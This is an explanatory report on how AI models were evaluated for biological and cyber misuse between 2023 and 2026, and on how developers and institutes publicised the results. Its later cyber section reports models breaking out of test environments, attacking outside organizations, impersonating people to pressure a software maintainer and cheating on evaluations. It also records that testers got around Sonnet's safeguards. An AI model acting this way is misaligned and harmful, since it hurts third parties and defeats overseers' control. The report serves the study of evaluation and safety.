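UK AISI also assessed both models' abilities in biology but published none of its findings. The two reports state only that the institute was not publishing them "at this time", so all the biology results they contain come from US testing.

*Our First Year*, written by UK AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, for the institute's first anniversary, said that it had evaluated 16 models but could not release all the results because they often contained sensitive material. This reason is easier to understand for questions and answers than for overall scores, because UK AISI had published scores of that kind in May 2024.

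UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report* explains that the May results came from April tests of models the public could already use. The institute tested five models from major developers and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It shared detailed findings with each developer, but readers could not tell which model was which. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) added that outsiders did not know whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

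UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* reports that the institute asked the models more than 600 private questions on biology and chemistry. The models had to write their own answers, which another model marked. For comparison, people with doctorates or relevant work experience answered questions in their own field, with web search and up to an hour for each question. Most of the models did about as well as these experts. One gave more incomplete answers than the experts did, and another was slightly weaker.

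The comparison with experts was useful but rough. In three of the four subject areas, only two or three experts answered each question. The automated marker rarely accepted an answer that human markers had called wrong, but it was less reliable on partly correct answers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.52 between the automated marker and the human markers, and 0.8 among the human markers.

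Models looked more capable in biology in the British results than in the American ones because the two institutes tested different skills. UK AISI's questions were largely about scientific knowledge, which models had already learned well, and models available in April matched experts. Many of US AISI's questions required a model to read a figure or carry out a calculation, and a newer model in October fell below experts in most categories.

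Readers could not use UK AISI's private questions to compare Sonnet and o1 with the models tested in April, or learn how any particular model had done on them. UK AISI did not name the models when it published scores in May, and the joint reports, which did name them, left out its biology scores.

UK AISI later disclosed that in 2024 it had tested the first model to outscore biology PhD holders on AISI's private biology questions. If that model was Sonnet or o1, the unpublished British results were more striking than the published American ones. But the PhD holders averaged only 40% to 50%, so a model could outscore them and still get many answers wrong.

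### What a short test can establish

The institutes warn in both reports that their results do not indicate whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The British government had taken this position from the start. In a 2023 statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, it said that the institute would not designate any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions.

The test methods alone make a low score weak evidence of safety, because a wrong answer may come from a poor prompt or faulty tools rather than a lack of ability. The institutes expected the public to find better ways of using both models after release. They also spent much less on the tests than paying people to do the same work would have cost, so a user with more money could get better results from the models. Low scores were particularly weak evidence for o1 because of its known faults.

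The institutes wrote that once a model matches experts on multiple-choice questions, testers need other methods, such as laboratory uplift trials. US AISI said it remained uncertain how o1's abilities in biology would translate into real-world risk.

The tests were better suited to comparing a new model with its rivals. US AISI found that o1's biology scores were generally comparable to those of the best public models it had tested for comparison. Releasing o1 therefore probably gave people little additional help with biology, at least on the kinds of task in LAB-Bench.

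NIST reported that both institutes found that people could get around the safeguards in the version of Sonnet they tested, so those safeguards offered little additional reassurance. The institutes did not publish a safeguard test of o1.

In October 2024, UK AISI was still working on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer should take precautions. It hoped eventually to decide in advance which test results would mean a model had crossed one. Without such thresholds, the institutes could tell a developer what they had found before launch, but the developer had to decide how much it mattered.

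The tests probably benefited mainly the governments and developers who saw the full results. Governments gained an independent check on companies' claims and could draw on security expertise that few private testers have. The public learned that the tests had taken place and saw some of the scores, but only from the biology tests least closely related to weapons.

### How the institutes test now

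Access is still voluntary, but the institutes now help find weaknesses in safeguards as well as measure what models can do. OpenAI describes working with both institutes to red-team its safeguards against biological misuse. In May 2026, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers testing of high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

UK AISI has also become more open about biology, mostly by publishing trends across many models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions and laboratory troubleshooting. UK AISI names individual models in some of its cyber evaluations.

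CAISI, the American centre, has also tested models from China. Its report on GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, combined the centre's own tests of capabilities, security and safeguards with the developer's published results. It compared the model with earlier American and Chinese ones. The centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

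## How models were tested for cyber misuse

Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI hired outside security specialists to test whether the model could help someone find and exploit weaknesses in software. Other testers examined social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving away access or information. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI concluded that the model's cyber abilities were "not vastly superior" to those of earlier language models, but it thought GPT-4 continued a trend of making some steps in a successful attack easier.

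The specialists found GPT-4 more useful for writing, summarising and explaining than for difficult technical work, where existing tools did as well or better. It invented facts, and it could process only a limited amount of text at once, which made large programs hard to analyse.

These testers assessed uplift by comparing GPT-4 with the tools attackers already had, much as the biology testers compared it with search engines. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks the testers tried or how often the model succeeded, so nobody outside the company could repeat the exercise on the next model and measure the change.

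### Capture-the-flag challenges

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how UK AISI started in 2023 with conversations that probed what models knew, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges and later to simulated attacks with many steps.

A capture-the-flag challenge is a security puzzle in which the model must find a string of characters, called the flag, that the tester has hidden in a practice computer system cut off from real targets. The tester's software sends the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model writes its next action, the software carries it out, and the model receives the result and a record of everything it has done so far. This repeats until the model submits the flag or runs out of steps. US AISI allowed 100 messages per attempt.

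A computer can mark the result, so testers can run hundreds of attempts without an expert judging each one. However, a model that completes everything but the last part scores the same as one that never started.

The institutes reported two measures. Pass@1 is the average share of single attempts that succeed. Pass@N is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least one of N attempts, and the institutes usually set N to 10. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model that succeeds one time in ten therefore has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

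US AISI and UK AISI justify the more generous measure by arguing that users can often easily check whether the model has succeeded, and try again if it has not. The measure is fair for an attacker who can rehearse on a private copy of the target's software, where nine failures waste only time and money. It is less fair for an attack on a live system, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders. It would also suit biology poorly, because novices often cannot tell which answer is right.

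### The joint results on public challenges

US AISI used Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13 of them (32.5%) in at least one of ten attempts, while the best comparison model solved 14 (35%).

The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary if the testers had drawn a different set of similar tasks. For a score of 32.5% on 40 tasks, it is √(0.325 × 0.675 / 40), or about 7 percentage points. The gap between the two models was 2.5 points, or one task, which is almost no evidence about which model was better.

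A month later, US AISI published its results for OpenAI's o1 and listed the same version of Sonnet at 35%. Sonnet had solved 14 challenges this time, one more than in the previous test, which was enough to remove the gap.

In that second test o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges (45%), while the best comparison models each solved 14 (35%). The standard error on each score was about 8 points, so the 10-point gap is again unimpressive. But all the models attempted the same challenges, so a task-by-task comparison is more informative. US AISI and UK AISI report that o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, which means it solved the same 14 as each of the best comparison models, plus four more. If o1 and one of those models were equally good, there would be about a 1 in 16 chance that all four differences favoured o1. This is suggestive evidence of a real but narrow improvement. Three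 of o1's successes were challenges that no other model had solved, all in cryptography.

o1 succeeded on about 35% of attempts, but its results varied widely between challenges. In ten tries at each, it solved 13 challenges every time, five only some of the time, and 22 never. If every challenge had been equally hard, it would have solved nearly all of them at least once. Repeated attempts therefore helped only with a few borderline challenges.

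o1 did worse on challenges that had taken human competitors longer to solve. Each challenge is listed with the time that passed in the original competition before the first team solved it. o1 solved all 11 challenges that a team had solved within 11 minutes, seven of the 13 that took between 20 and 75 minutes, and none of the 16 that took longer. These times are a rough guide to difficulty, since teams differed in size and may not have started every challenge right away.

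### The joint results by skill level

UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and asked specialists to rate the skill level each one required. A "technical non-expert" has some technical background, such as in software engineering, but little or no security knowledge. An "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience, and a "practitioner" has three to ten. The table gives the share of challenges solved in at least one of ten attempts.

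| Skill level | Sonnet | Best comparison model in Sonnet's test | o1 | Best comparison model in o1's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Apprentice | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |

The o1 report gives two different figures for o1 at apprentice level, 46% in its summary and 36% in its detailed results. NIST's own summary, updated in February 2025, also gives 36%, so that is probably the right number.

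Only 13 or 14 challenges were at apprentice level, so the standard error is about 13 points. Sonnet's score rose from 36% in the first test to 46% in the second, a difference of about one challenge. The gaps in that row are too small to rank the models. The drop from the first row to the second is much larger and appears for every model. In late 2024 the best models could do most of what UK AISI expected of a technically minded beginner and perhaps a third to a half of what it expected of a junior professional. There were too few harder challenges to say much about them, and every model in the Sonnet test failed three of those.

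The two institutes also ranked the models differently, with o1 ahead of Sonnet on the American challenges and slightly behind on the British ones. The difference could be due to chance, o1's trouble with software tools, or the cryptography challenges that only o1 solved. A reader who saw only one institute's figures could easily have misjudged which model was more capable.

### Private tasks and human readers

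Competitors often publish their solutions to public challenges. If a model was trained on those solutions, a high score partly measures memory. UK AISI had its staff and outside specialists write private tasks to avoid this problem and to cover kinds of misuse that competitions leave out.

Sonnet did slightly worse on the private tasks than on the public ones. UK AISI thought this could be consistent with some memorisation, but the difference was highly uncertain because there were few tasks, the two sets covered different skills, and the specialists who rated difficulty knew which tasks were private. Still, Sonnet did well enough on the private tasks that memorisation alone can't explain its results. Outsiders cannot repeat the test on private tasks or check whether those tasks deserve their difficulty ratings.

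A score also does not show why a model failed. The model may have lacked the skill, misread an instruction or struggled with a faulty tool, and these have very different implications for what an attacker could do with it. For the o1 test, security specialists from US AISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the records of what the models had done. They assessed how difficult and realistic the challenges were and how the models' strengths and weaknesses might carry over to real work. Their assessments were probably some of the most useful evidence from the test, but the institutes did not publish their conclusions.

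For its own follow-up on Sonnet, UK AISI had staff work with the model on three challenges it had failed, giving hints or correcting its output, to find the least help it needed. Sonnet made a promising start on all three but completed none of them, even with help. Three challenges are too few for a general conclusion, but they suggest that a person working with the model in October 2024 would still have had to do much of the hardest part.

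### From puzzles to real attacks

Puzzle scores can overstate or understate what a model could do in a real attack. Each puzzle has a designed solution, usually in a small system that no one is defending. A real target may have no such weakness, and UK AISI notes that attackers have to chain dozens of steps together across many machines, over hours, days or weeks. A model that solves isolated puzzles may go off track in a longer operation.

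The institutes tested models working alone, with simple software and a limited budget. A skilled attacker could supply the judgement that the model lacks and use the model only where it saves time. The challenges also left out some kinds of work. UK AISI, for instance, did not test social engineering, although OpenAI's specialists had found in 2023 that GPT-4 could write convincing messages.

Neither institute compared people who had a model with people who did not. The move to automatic scoring let testers track results from one model to the next, but it was a less direct test of uplift, which GPT-4's testers had tried to assess. UK AISI acknowledged this limitation and wrote that it would seek to run studies with human participants.

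Defenders use the same skills as attackers, and the institutes write that the balance between the two shifts over time and depends partly on factors outside the models. So a higher score means a model can do more security work, but whether the public is worse off depends on who gets access first and how fast organizations install patches.

### How far results had moved by 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI tested it on challenges at the level of a veteran expert. No model had completed one before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over its attempts, a stricter standard than the best of ten that the institutes used in 2024. It also had a far larger budget, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable, but no plausible adjustment would eliminate a gap that large.

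UK AISI built cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in six of ten attempts. The rise from three to six could be luck, but the newer version also finished a second range, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in three of ten attempts.

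UK AISI also estimated the length of the longest tasks that models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

By then the measurement was becoming unreliable. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even under a deliberately low cap on how much text it could process. Without the cap, success rates were so high that UK AISI could not calculate a limit. Many task lengths were also experts' estimates rather than measured times, and only a few experts had timed themselves on the longest tasks. The exact doubling time is therefore doubtful, although the trend is clearly upward.

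The ranges were easier than most real targets because they had no active defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and gave it network access from the start. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business systems by itself, but UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The institute plans to add live defences to future ranges.

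Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber abilities. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. This is a reasonable warning against treating a test score as a forecast of damage, but it is weaker evidence that the abilities were not real, because developers put safeguards on public models and defenders were using the new models too. The article also describes an initiative of more than $100 million that Anthropic launched to secure critical software.

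Safeguards on closed models matter less once anyone can download the weights of a similarly capable model. In mid-2026, UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

### When models under test acted on real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI said the models had gone to "extreme lengths" to obtain the test's solution.

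OpenAI published its full findings on 26 August, the same day that two independent research firms published reports (Forlini, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided that the test did not need to stop (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The models had also got into other outside parties' systems.

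Nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

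UK AISI found its own case on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance.

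Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that UK AISI gave the models in its test internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic's partner did so by accident. The models in UK AISI's test therefore did not have to escape from anything. The institute wanted to measure what models could do under a real attacker's conditions, and it switched off the developers' cyber filters for the same reason. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

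In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. Anthropic later reported replaying parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning. It has given METR, the independent testing organization, wide access to investigate.

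The set-up contained mistakes, but they do not seem to fully explain the incidents. UK AISI says some of its runs wrongly led the model to conclude that no permitted solution existed. However, models also went beyond the task in runs where they had what they needed to solve it as intended. UK AISI could not tell when a model had recognised that it was acting in the real world.

The incidents do not show that models behave this way in ordinary use, because these models had been told to break into something and were running without the filters that protect public products. Anthropic calculated that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is a large improvement,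 but 30% is still far too high for a test with an open connection to the internet.

Capture-the-flag scoring may be part of the problem, because the marking program checks only whether the model found the string, not how. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Staff in the 2024 test of Sonnet had already seen the model try to reach blocked websites, and they listed this among technical faults that might have lowered its score. Similar behaviour by a much more capable model can harm people not involved in the test.

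Testers have since tightened their procedures. UK AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can stop a run in progress, along with checks that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic has set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. In September, UK AISI also ran simulations to test whether models would attack shared software without permission, and GPT-6 Astra attempted this more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Stricter isolation protects outsiders, but it also makes test conditions less like a real attacker's, so testers may underestimate what the model could do.

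## How developers announced the results

Very few people outside the companies saw the records of the biology tests. Most people learned about the 2023 findings from a system card, a blog post, two statements to the US Senate and a few press interviews with testers. In January 2024, OpenAI also published a web page about its controlled study. Developers or their contractors wrote all of these sources except the interviews.

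Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the company's biology project to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, the day before Anthropic published its post about it (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had worked with Anthropic on the testing, gave the other Senate statement that December.

| Announcement | Headline claim | Evidence shown | What a reader could not check |
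|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 system card, March 2023 | The model makes public but hard-to-find information quicker to obtain and easier to understand | Testers' general findings, with no average for the time saved | How many testers and questions there were, and how much of the saving came from biology |
| Testers' interviews, March and April 2023 | Anything from "not that scary" to a significant danger | Personal impressions after 10 to 40 hours of testing | What the testers had asked, and whether those who spoke were typical |
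| Amodei's testimony, July 2023 | Within two to three years, models may supply all the knowledge that attackers now lack | A statement that current models do this "incompletely and unreliably" | The scores, the trend behind the forecast, and which officials had seen the results |
| Anthropic's post, July 2023 | Models might soon endanger national security if developers do nothing | The hours of expert work and an outline of the method | The questions, the scores, and how well the safeguards worked |
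| Casagrande's statement, December 2023 | Models can give an attacker accurate information, and they are improving | How often Gryphon repeated its questions, and a comparison with simulated older models | The success rates and the size of the improvement |
| OpenAI's study page, January 2024 | GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" | The design, group sizes and average scores | The full set of tasks and the marking rubric |

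Amodei gave almost no figures to support the most alarming claim, while OpenAI published the most figures with its reassuring study. This is partly because experts who question a model form impressions of it, whereas a controlled comparison produces scores. But Anthropic had also developed quantitative tests during its project and published no results from them.

### The system card and the testers who spoke

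OpenAI was unusually open by the standards of early 2023. Its GPT-4 system card had three pages on weapons, which Cambridge researcher John Burden described to Gaulkin as "quite novel". Burden had seen policy papers on such risks, but no developer had described what a particular system could do. He also thought that internal testing could pressure an organization to "shove things under the rug".

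OpenAI published samples of testers' prompts and GPT-4's replies on subjects such as disinformation and hate speech, but gave few specific examples for weapons. Sarah Shoker, who worked on the national-security testing at OpenAI, said the aim was to inform "good-faith readers without informing bad actors".

OpenAI wrote that it had reduced harmful answers in the public version, but that "many risks still remain". In the Financial Times, Murgia made the stronger claim that the testers' findings had allowed OpenAI to "ensure such results would not appear" after the release. OpenAI gave no details that would have let readers judge how much safer the public version was.

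Interviews with testers could have filled some of these gaps, but the testers Gaulkin contacted offered impressions and did not disclose specifics. Murgia opened with Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, who saw a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry". White had also connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and other outside sources, so his concern was partly about a system with extra tools.

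Lauren Kahn gave the two publications quite different quotes. Kahn told Gaulkin that GPT-4 was not "that scary", but two weeks later told Murgia, about cyber attacks against military systems, "I wasn't expecting it to be quite such a detailed how-to". The remarks are compatible, since a tester can be surprised by how detailed a model's answers are and still think they add little to what attackers already have. But anyone who read only one of the articles would have been misled about Kahn's view.

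### A forecast that lost its condition

In its July 2023 post, Anthropic called the details of its findings "highly sensitive" but thought it important to share the conclusions, so it published a warning and a timescale without the data behind them. It qualified the warning by saying that the effects were "likely small today".

In his written testimony, Amodei described current models as showing only "the first, nascent signs of risk", but warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" over the next two to three years. He wrote that a "straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing knowledge, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

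Amodei left out that condition when summarising the testimony aloud, according to the official transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The written version had warned that more people might gain the "technical capability" for a large attack, while Amodei spoke of "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". Senators therefore heard a stronger forecast than the written one, since having the capability for an attack is far from carrying one out. However, opening statements have to be short, and Amodei went on to mention Anthropic's own safeguards.

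The timescale also became shorter as people repeated it. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened by saying that several witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and added that it "may be shorter". At the end, Amodei told senators to focus on 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported that Amodei feared such misuse "in as little as two years". That sentence represented Amodei's dates fairly but did not mention safeguards. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* reported that the testimony had worried both parties.

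Amodei did not explain how the extrapolation worked. The testimony included general figures on AI progress: the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Amodei multiplied these together as a rough measure of a system's power. Their product grows about 6- to 20-fold a year, or roughly 30- to 8,000-fold over the forecast period. Even a narrower range could not be used to predict how often a future model would answer a biology question correctly.

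Amodei did not mention Gryphon's comparison with simulated older models, which was more relevant evidence. He instead reported that Anthropic had briefed government officials and private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting", and offered senators private briefings. Private briefings were a sensible way to get sensitive details to people who needed them, but the public had to rely on the reactions of unnamed people to unpublished evidence.

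Blumenthal pointed out that AI companies had no duty to report a dangerous discovery to anyone. All three witnesses supported a reporting requirement. Amodei said that Anthropic was already piloting a disclosure process, but described it as "less about reporting to the public, more about making the other companies aware".

### What the contractor added

In a "high-level summary of what can be shared publicly", Casagrande told the Senate more than Amodei had, including the approximate number of questions and how often Gryphon had asked them. Anthropic could presumably have published the same facts in July without helping an attacker.

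Casagrande also acknowledged that there was no large enough controlled comparison, which Amodei had not mentioned to the subcommittee. Amodei's testimony that models could supply some knowledge that "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks" gave the impression that they were already better than a search engine.

OpenAI described the problem differently. Its system card had called the information public but hard to find, and by January 2024 the company had concluded that dangerous biological information was "relatively easily accessible, even without AI". The two companies may have been referring to different kinds of knowledge, but neither published its full set of questions, so outsiders could not tell whether they disagreed. Amodei's description made the models sound more dangerous and OpenAI's made GPT-4 sound less so, which suited the announcements in which they appeared.

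### How a small effect became no risk

OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift" in the second sentence of its study page. Much further down, it wrote of the same scores that the research-only version of GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". The study was too small to establish the upper limit implied by "at most", whereas "may increase" leaves the size of the effect open.

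News outlets repeated OpenAI's upper limit. Bloomberg, in a passage that Marcus quotes, wrote that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk. Anders (2024) used the same phrase in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, written for the news site Semafor. The education company DeepLearning.AI went further in *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, reporting that the model posed "negligible additional risk" of someone building a weapon. OpenAI's study measured the quality of written answers, so it could not show how likely anyone was to build a weapon.

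Marcus warned the media that "company white papers are not peer-reviewed articles". The warning is fair, but OpenAI gave readers enough information to disagree with the company, and Marcus's own criticism relied on one of its footnotes. He also complained that OpenAI had not named its statistical test, but the appendix on the study page names the tests, and the page has a section for downloading data.

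RAND was not selling a model, but its publicity was even more reassuring than OpenAI's. RAND's newsletter item *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) said the results suggested that current models "do not increase the operational risk" of an attack by a nonstate actor. It also said the models were "not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". In the report's abstract, RAND wrote more carefully that using the models "did not measurably change the risk".

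Omitting the word "measurably" makes a failure to find a difference sound like proof that there is none. DailyAI quotes a caution from Christopher Mouton, who led the study, that future models might be able to close the knowledge gap. But his caution did not cover the uncertainty in the results for the models RAND had already tested.

Matthew Walsh raised a different objection in March 2024. RAND had studied only whether people could write a plan, so Walsh thought its conclusion about the risk of an attack "may be an overstatement". Walsh made the same criticism of OpenAI, which had studied access to information rather than the creation of a threat. The criticism is stronger against RAND's publicity than against OpenAI's page, where the summary of findings warns that information alone is not enough to create a threat. Still, OpenAI's phrase "biological threat creation accuracy" was a poor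 name for marks on written answers, because it could make the study sound more alarming and more conclusive than it was.

RAND's Brent and McKelvey argued nearly the opposite about the models of late 2025, in a paper with a title as categorical as the newsletter. They also warned that flawed safety assessments "may create a false sense of security".

### Public service or self-interest

Amodei presented Anthropic's announcement as a public service, writing that working on the most advanced models put the company in a position "to see ahead and warn about risks". Blumenthal seemed to agree, and told the witnesses that they had provided "objective, fact-based views". Kahn, who had no stake in Anthropic's warning, also saw a public benefit in OpenAI's testing, mainly because it got policymakers and technologists talking to each other.

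The best evidence for this view is that Amodei wanted the law to require every new model, including Anthropic's, to pass safety tests before release, and accepted that this could lead to "a substantial slowdown in AI development". A chief executive interested only in selling Claude would have had little reason to volunteer that. In February 2025 Anthropic also held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days because a controlled trial suggested that the model could help terrorists, according to a TIME investigation summarised by the news site Hvylya. Anthropic lost time in a competitive market, although the story also makes the company look conscientious.

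A more suspicious view is that frightening announcements advertise a model's power and encourage rules that hurt competitors. Nobody on the subcommittee accused Amodei of this, but two senators raised related worries. Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, feared that "one or two or three corporations" would control AI, and questioned Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic. Blumenthal warned that agencies often "become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate".

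Some evidence supports the suspicion. Amodei promoted the newly launched Claude 2 in his testimony, and Anthropic ended its post with a call for job applicants, as OpenAI did on its study page. Compulsory testing would be easier for Anthropic than for a small rival because Anthropic already had the experts and the tests. Amodei also listed the "uncontrolled release" of models alongside theft as a danger to the AI supply chain, which would worry any company that publishes its weights.

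Amodei's answers at the hearing were milder than the suspicion would suggest. Amodei told senators that the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited", and objected mainly to where the trend was heading. Yoshua Bengio, an academic at the University of Montreal and a longtime supporter of open-source software, went further and wanted governments to stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models. Blumenthal, who had heard that another company used graduate students to test for biological dangers, asked Amodei whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise, but declined to criticise any company and thought it more important that the rules could adapt as testers learned more.

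Critics of the warnings also had a stake in the debate. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that RAND's preliminary report of October 2023 oversimplified what it takes to make a biological weapon, according to DailyAI. His point about laboratory work was reasonable, and later trials have partly supported it. But Meta had openly released its Llama models, so it had a good deal to lose if governments restricted open weights.

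*Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article sponsored by the US State Department, criticizes hype but doesn't accuse any developer of inventing a threat. It describes how attention grew from OpenAI's system card, through a *Science* news story about a classroom exercise with chatbots, to the British prime minister's warnings and Biden's executive order. Its examples of exaggeration are mostly headlines, such as Vox's "ChatGPT could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy". OpenAI had said nothing so strong, and had listed the model's errors and the need for materials and equipment, cautions that were easy to lose as the story spread.

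Reassuring results can also benefit a developer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won't Make a Bioweapon* argued that OpenAI was under pressure from policymakers after the executive order and wanted to ease their concerns. Walsh thought a "perceived conflict of interest will linger" whenever companies pay for their own studies. But RAND, which had no product to protect, reached an equally reassuring conclusion, so the direction of OpenAI's result is not evidence of bias. Even Marcus guessed that OpenAI had understated the effect by accident.

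According to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, OpenAI reported in September 2024 that in its tests, its model o1-preview was significantly more useful than Google for helping trained experts plan an attack. OpenAI also said that the model could not meaningfully help novices, but the post argued that the test results "don't clearly establish this". As with the GPT-4 study, OpenAI disclosed evidence that its model might help experts but drew a more reassuring conclusion than the evidence could support.

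A developer's commercial motives are a good reason to ask for the data behind an announcement, but they do not make the announcement false. Anthropic's July 2023 forecast has turned out roughly right about the direction and timing of the risk, even though the warning was good publicity and the company published almost nothing readers could use to test it.

### Whether later reports were easier to interpret

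By mid-2025 developers were publishing far more figures than in 2023. That June, Epoch AI examined the biological risk evaluations in recent model cards from eight companies and found that most were still hard to interpret. Public benchmarks were the exception, because readers could look up the method and sample questions. They made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

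Models had nearly reached the maximum score on most of these benchmarks, so these scores, though the easiest results to understand, were becoming the least informative. A low score was reassuring, but a high one could mean either that the model was dangerous or that the test was too easy. Epoch AI hesitated to infer uplift even from the difficult virology test it rated most highly.

For the other evaluations, readers usually had to trust the company. Epoch AI gave an example from a trial of Claude Opus 4, in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so a participant with the model would apparently have to score 125% to reach the threshold. That is possible only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic did not state the range.

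Epoch AI accepted that some details could help an attacker, but doubted that this explained everything the companies left out. Publishing the range of possible scores is harmless, and describing who tested the model and how hard they tried to bring out its abilities usually is too. Developers also had a commercial reason to test or report too little, since a worrying result could mean extra safeguards and delays. Epoch AI therefore suggested that readers might trust outside evaluators, such as RAND and the government institutes, more. But these evaluators tested models less often, and both RAND and UK AISI had sometimes withheld the models' names.

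The companies also differed greatly in how much they reported. Anthropic described ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini, in less detail, and its biology section was shorter than the one for its earlier model o1. Google DeepMind and Meta reported even less, and Epoch AI found nothing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek to show whether they had tested for biological risk.

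Counting evaluations is a crude way to judge a report, since readers may learn less from ten vague tests than from one clear one. Comparing companies was also nearly impossible because each used its own private tests. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini was broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but nobody could say how it would have done in Anthropic's trial.

Epoch AI concluded that the published evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in tightening its safeguards for Opus 4, because the evidence did not rule out the danger. Readers could judge this for themselves more easily in 2025 than in 2023, at least for Anthropic's models, because the company now published thresholds and scores as well as a warning.

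## How much can be shared without creating new risks

If a developer publishes every question from a biology test, other researchers can check the questions' quality, repeat the test on other models and write a better one. But would-be attackers can also learn from the questions what experts think is worth asking. Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024) described an ongoing debate over this trade-off, in which some people worried that publicity about a model's weaknesses would only help adversaries.

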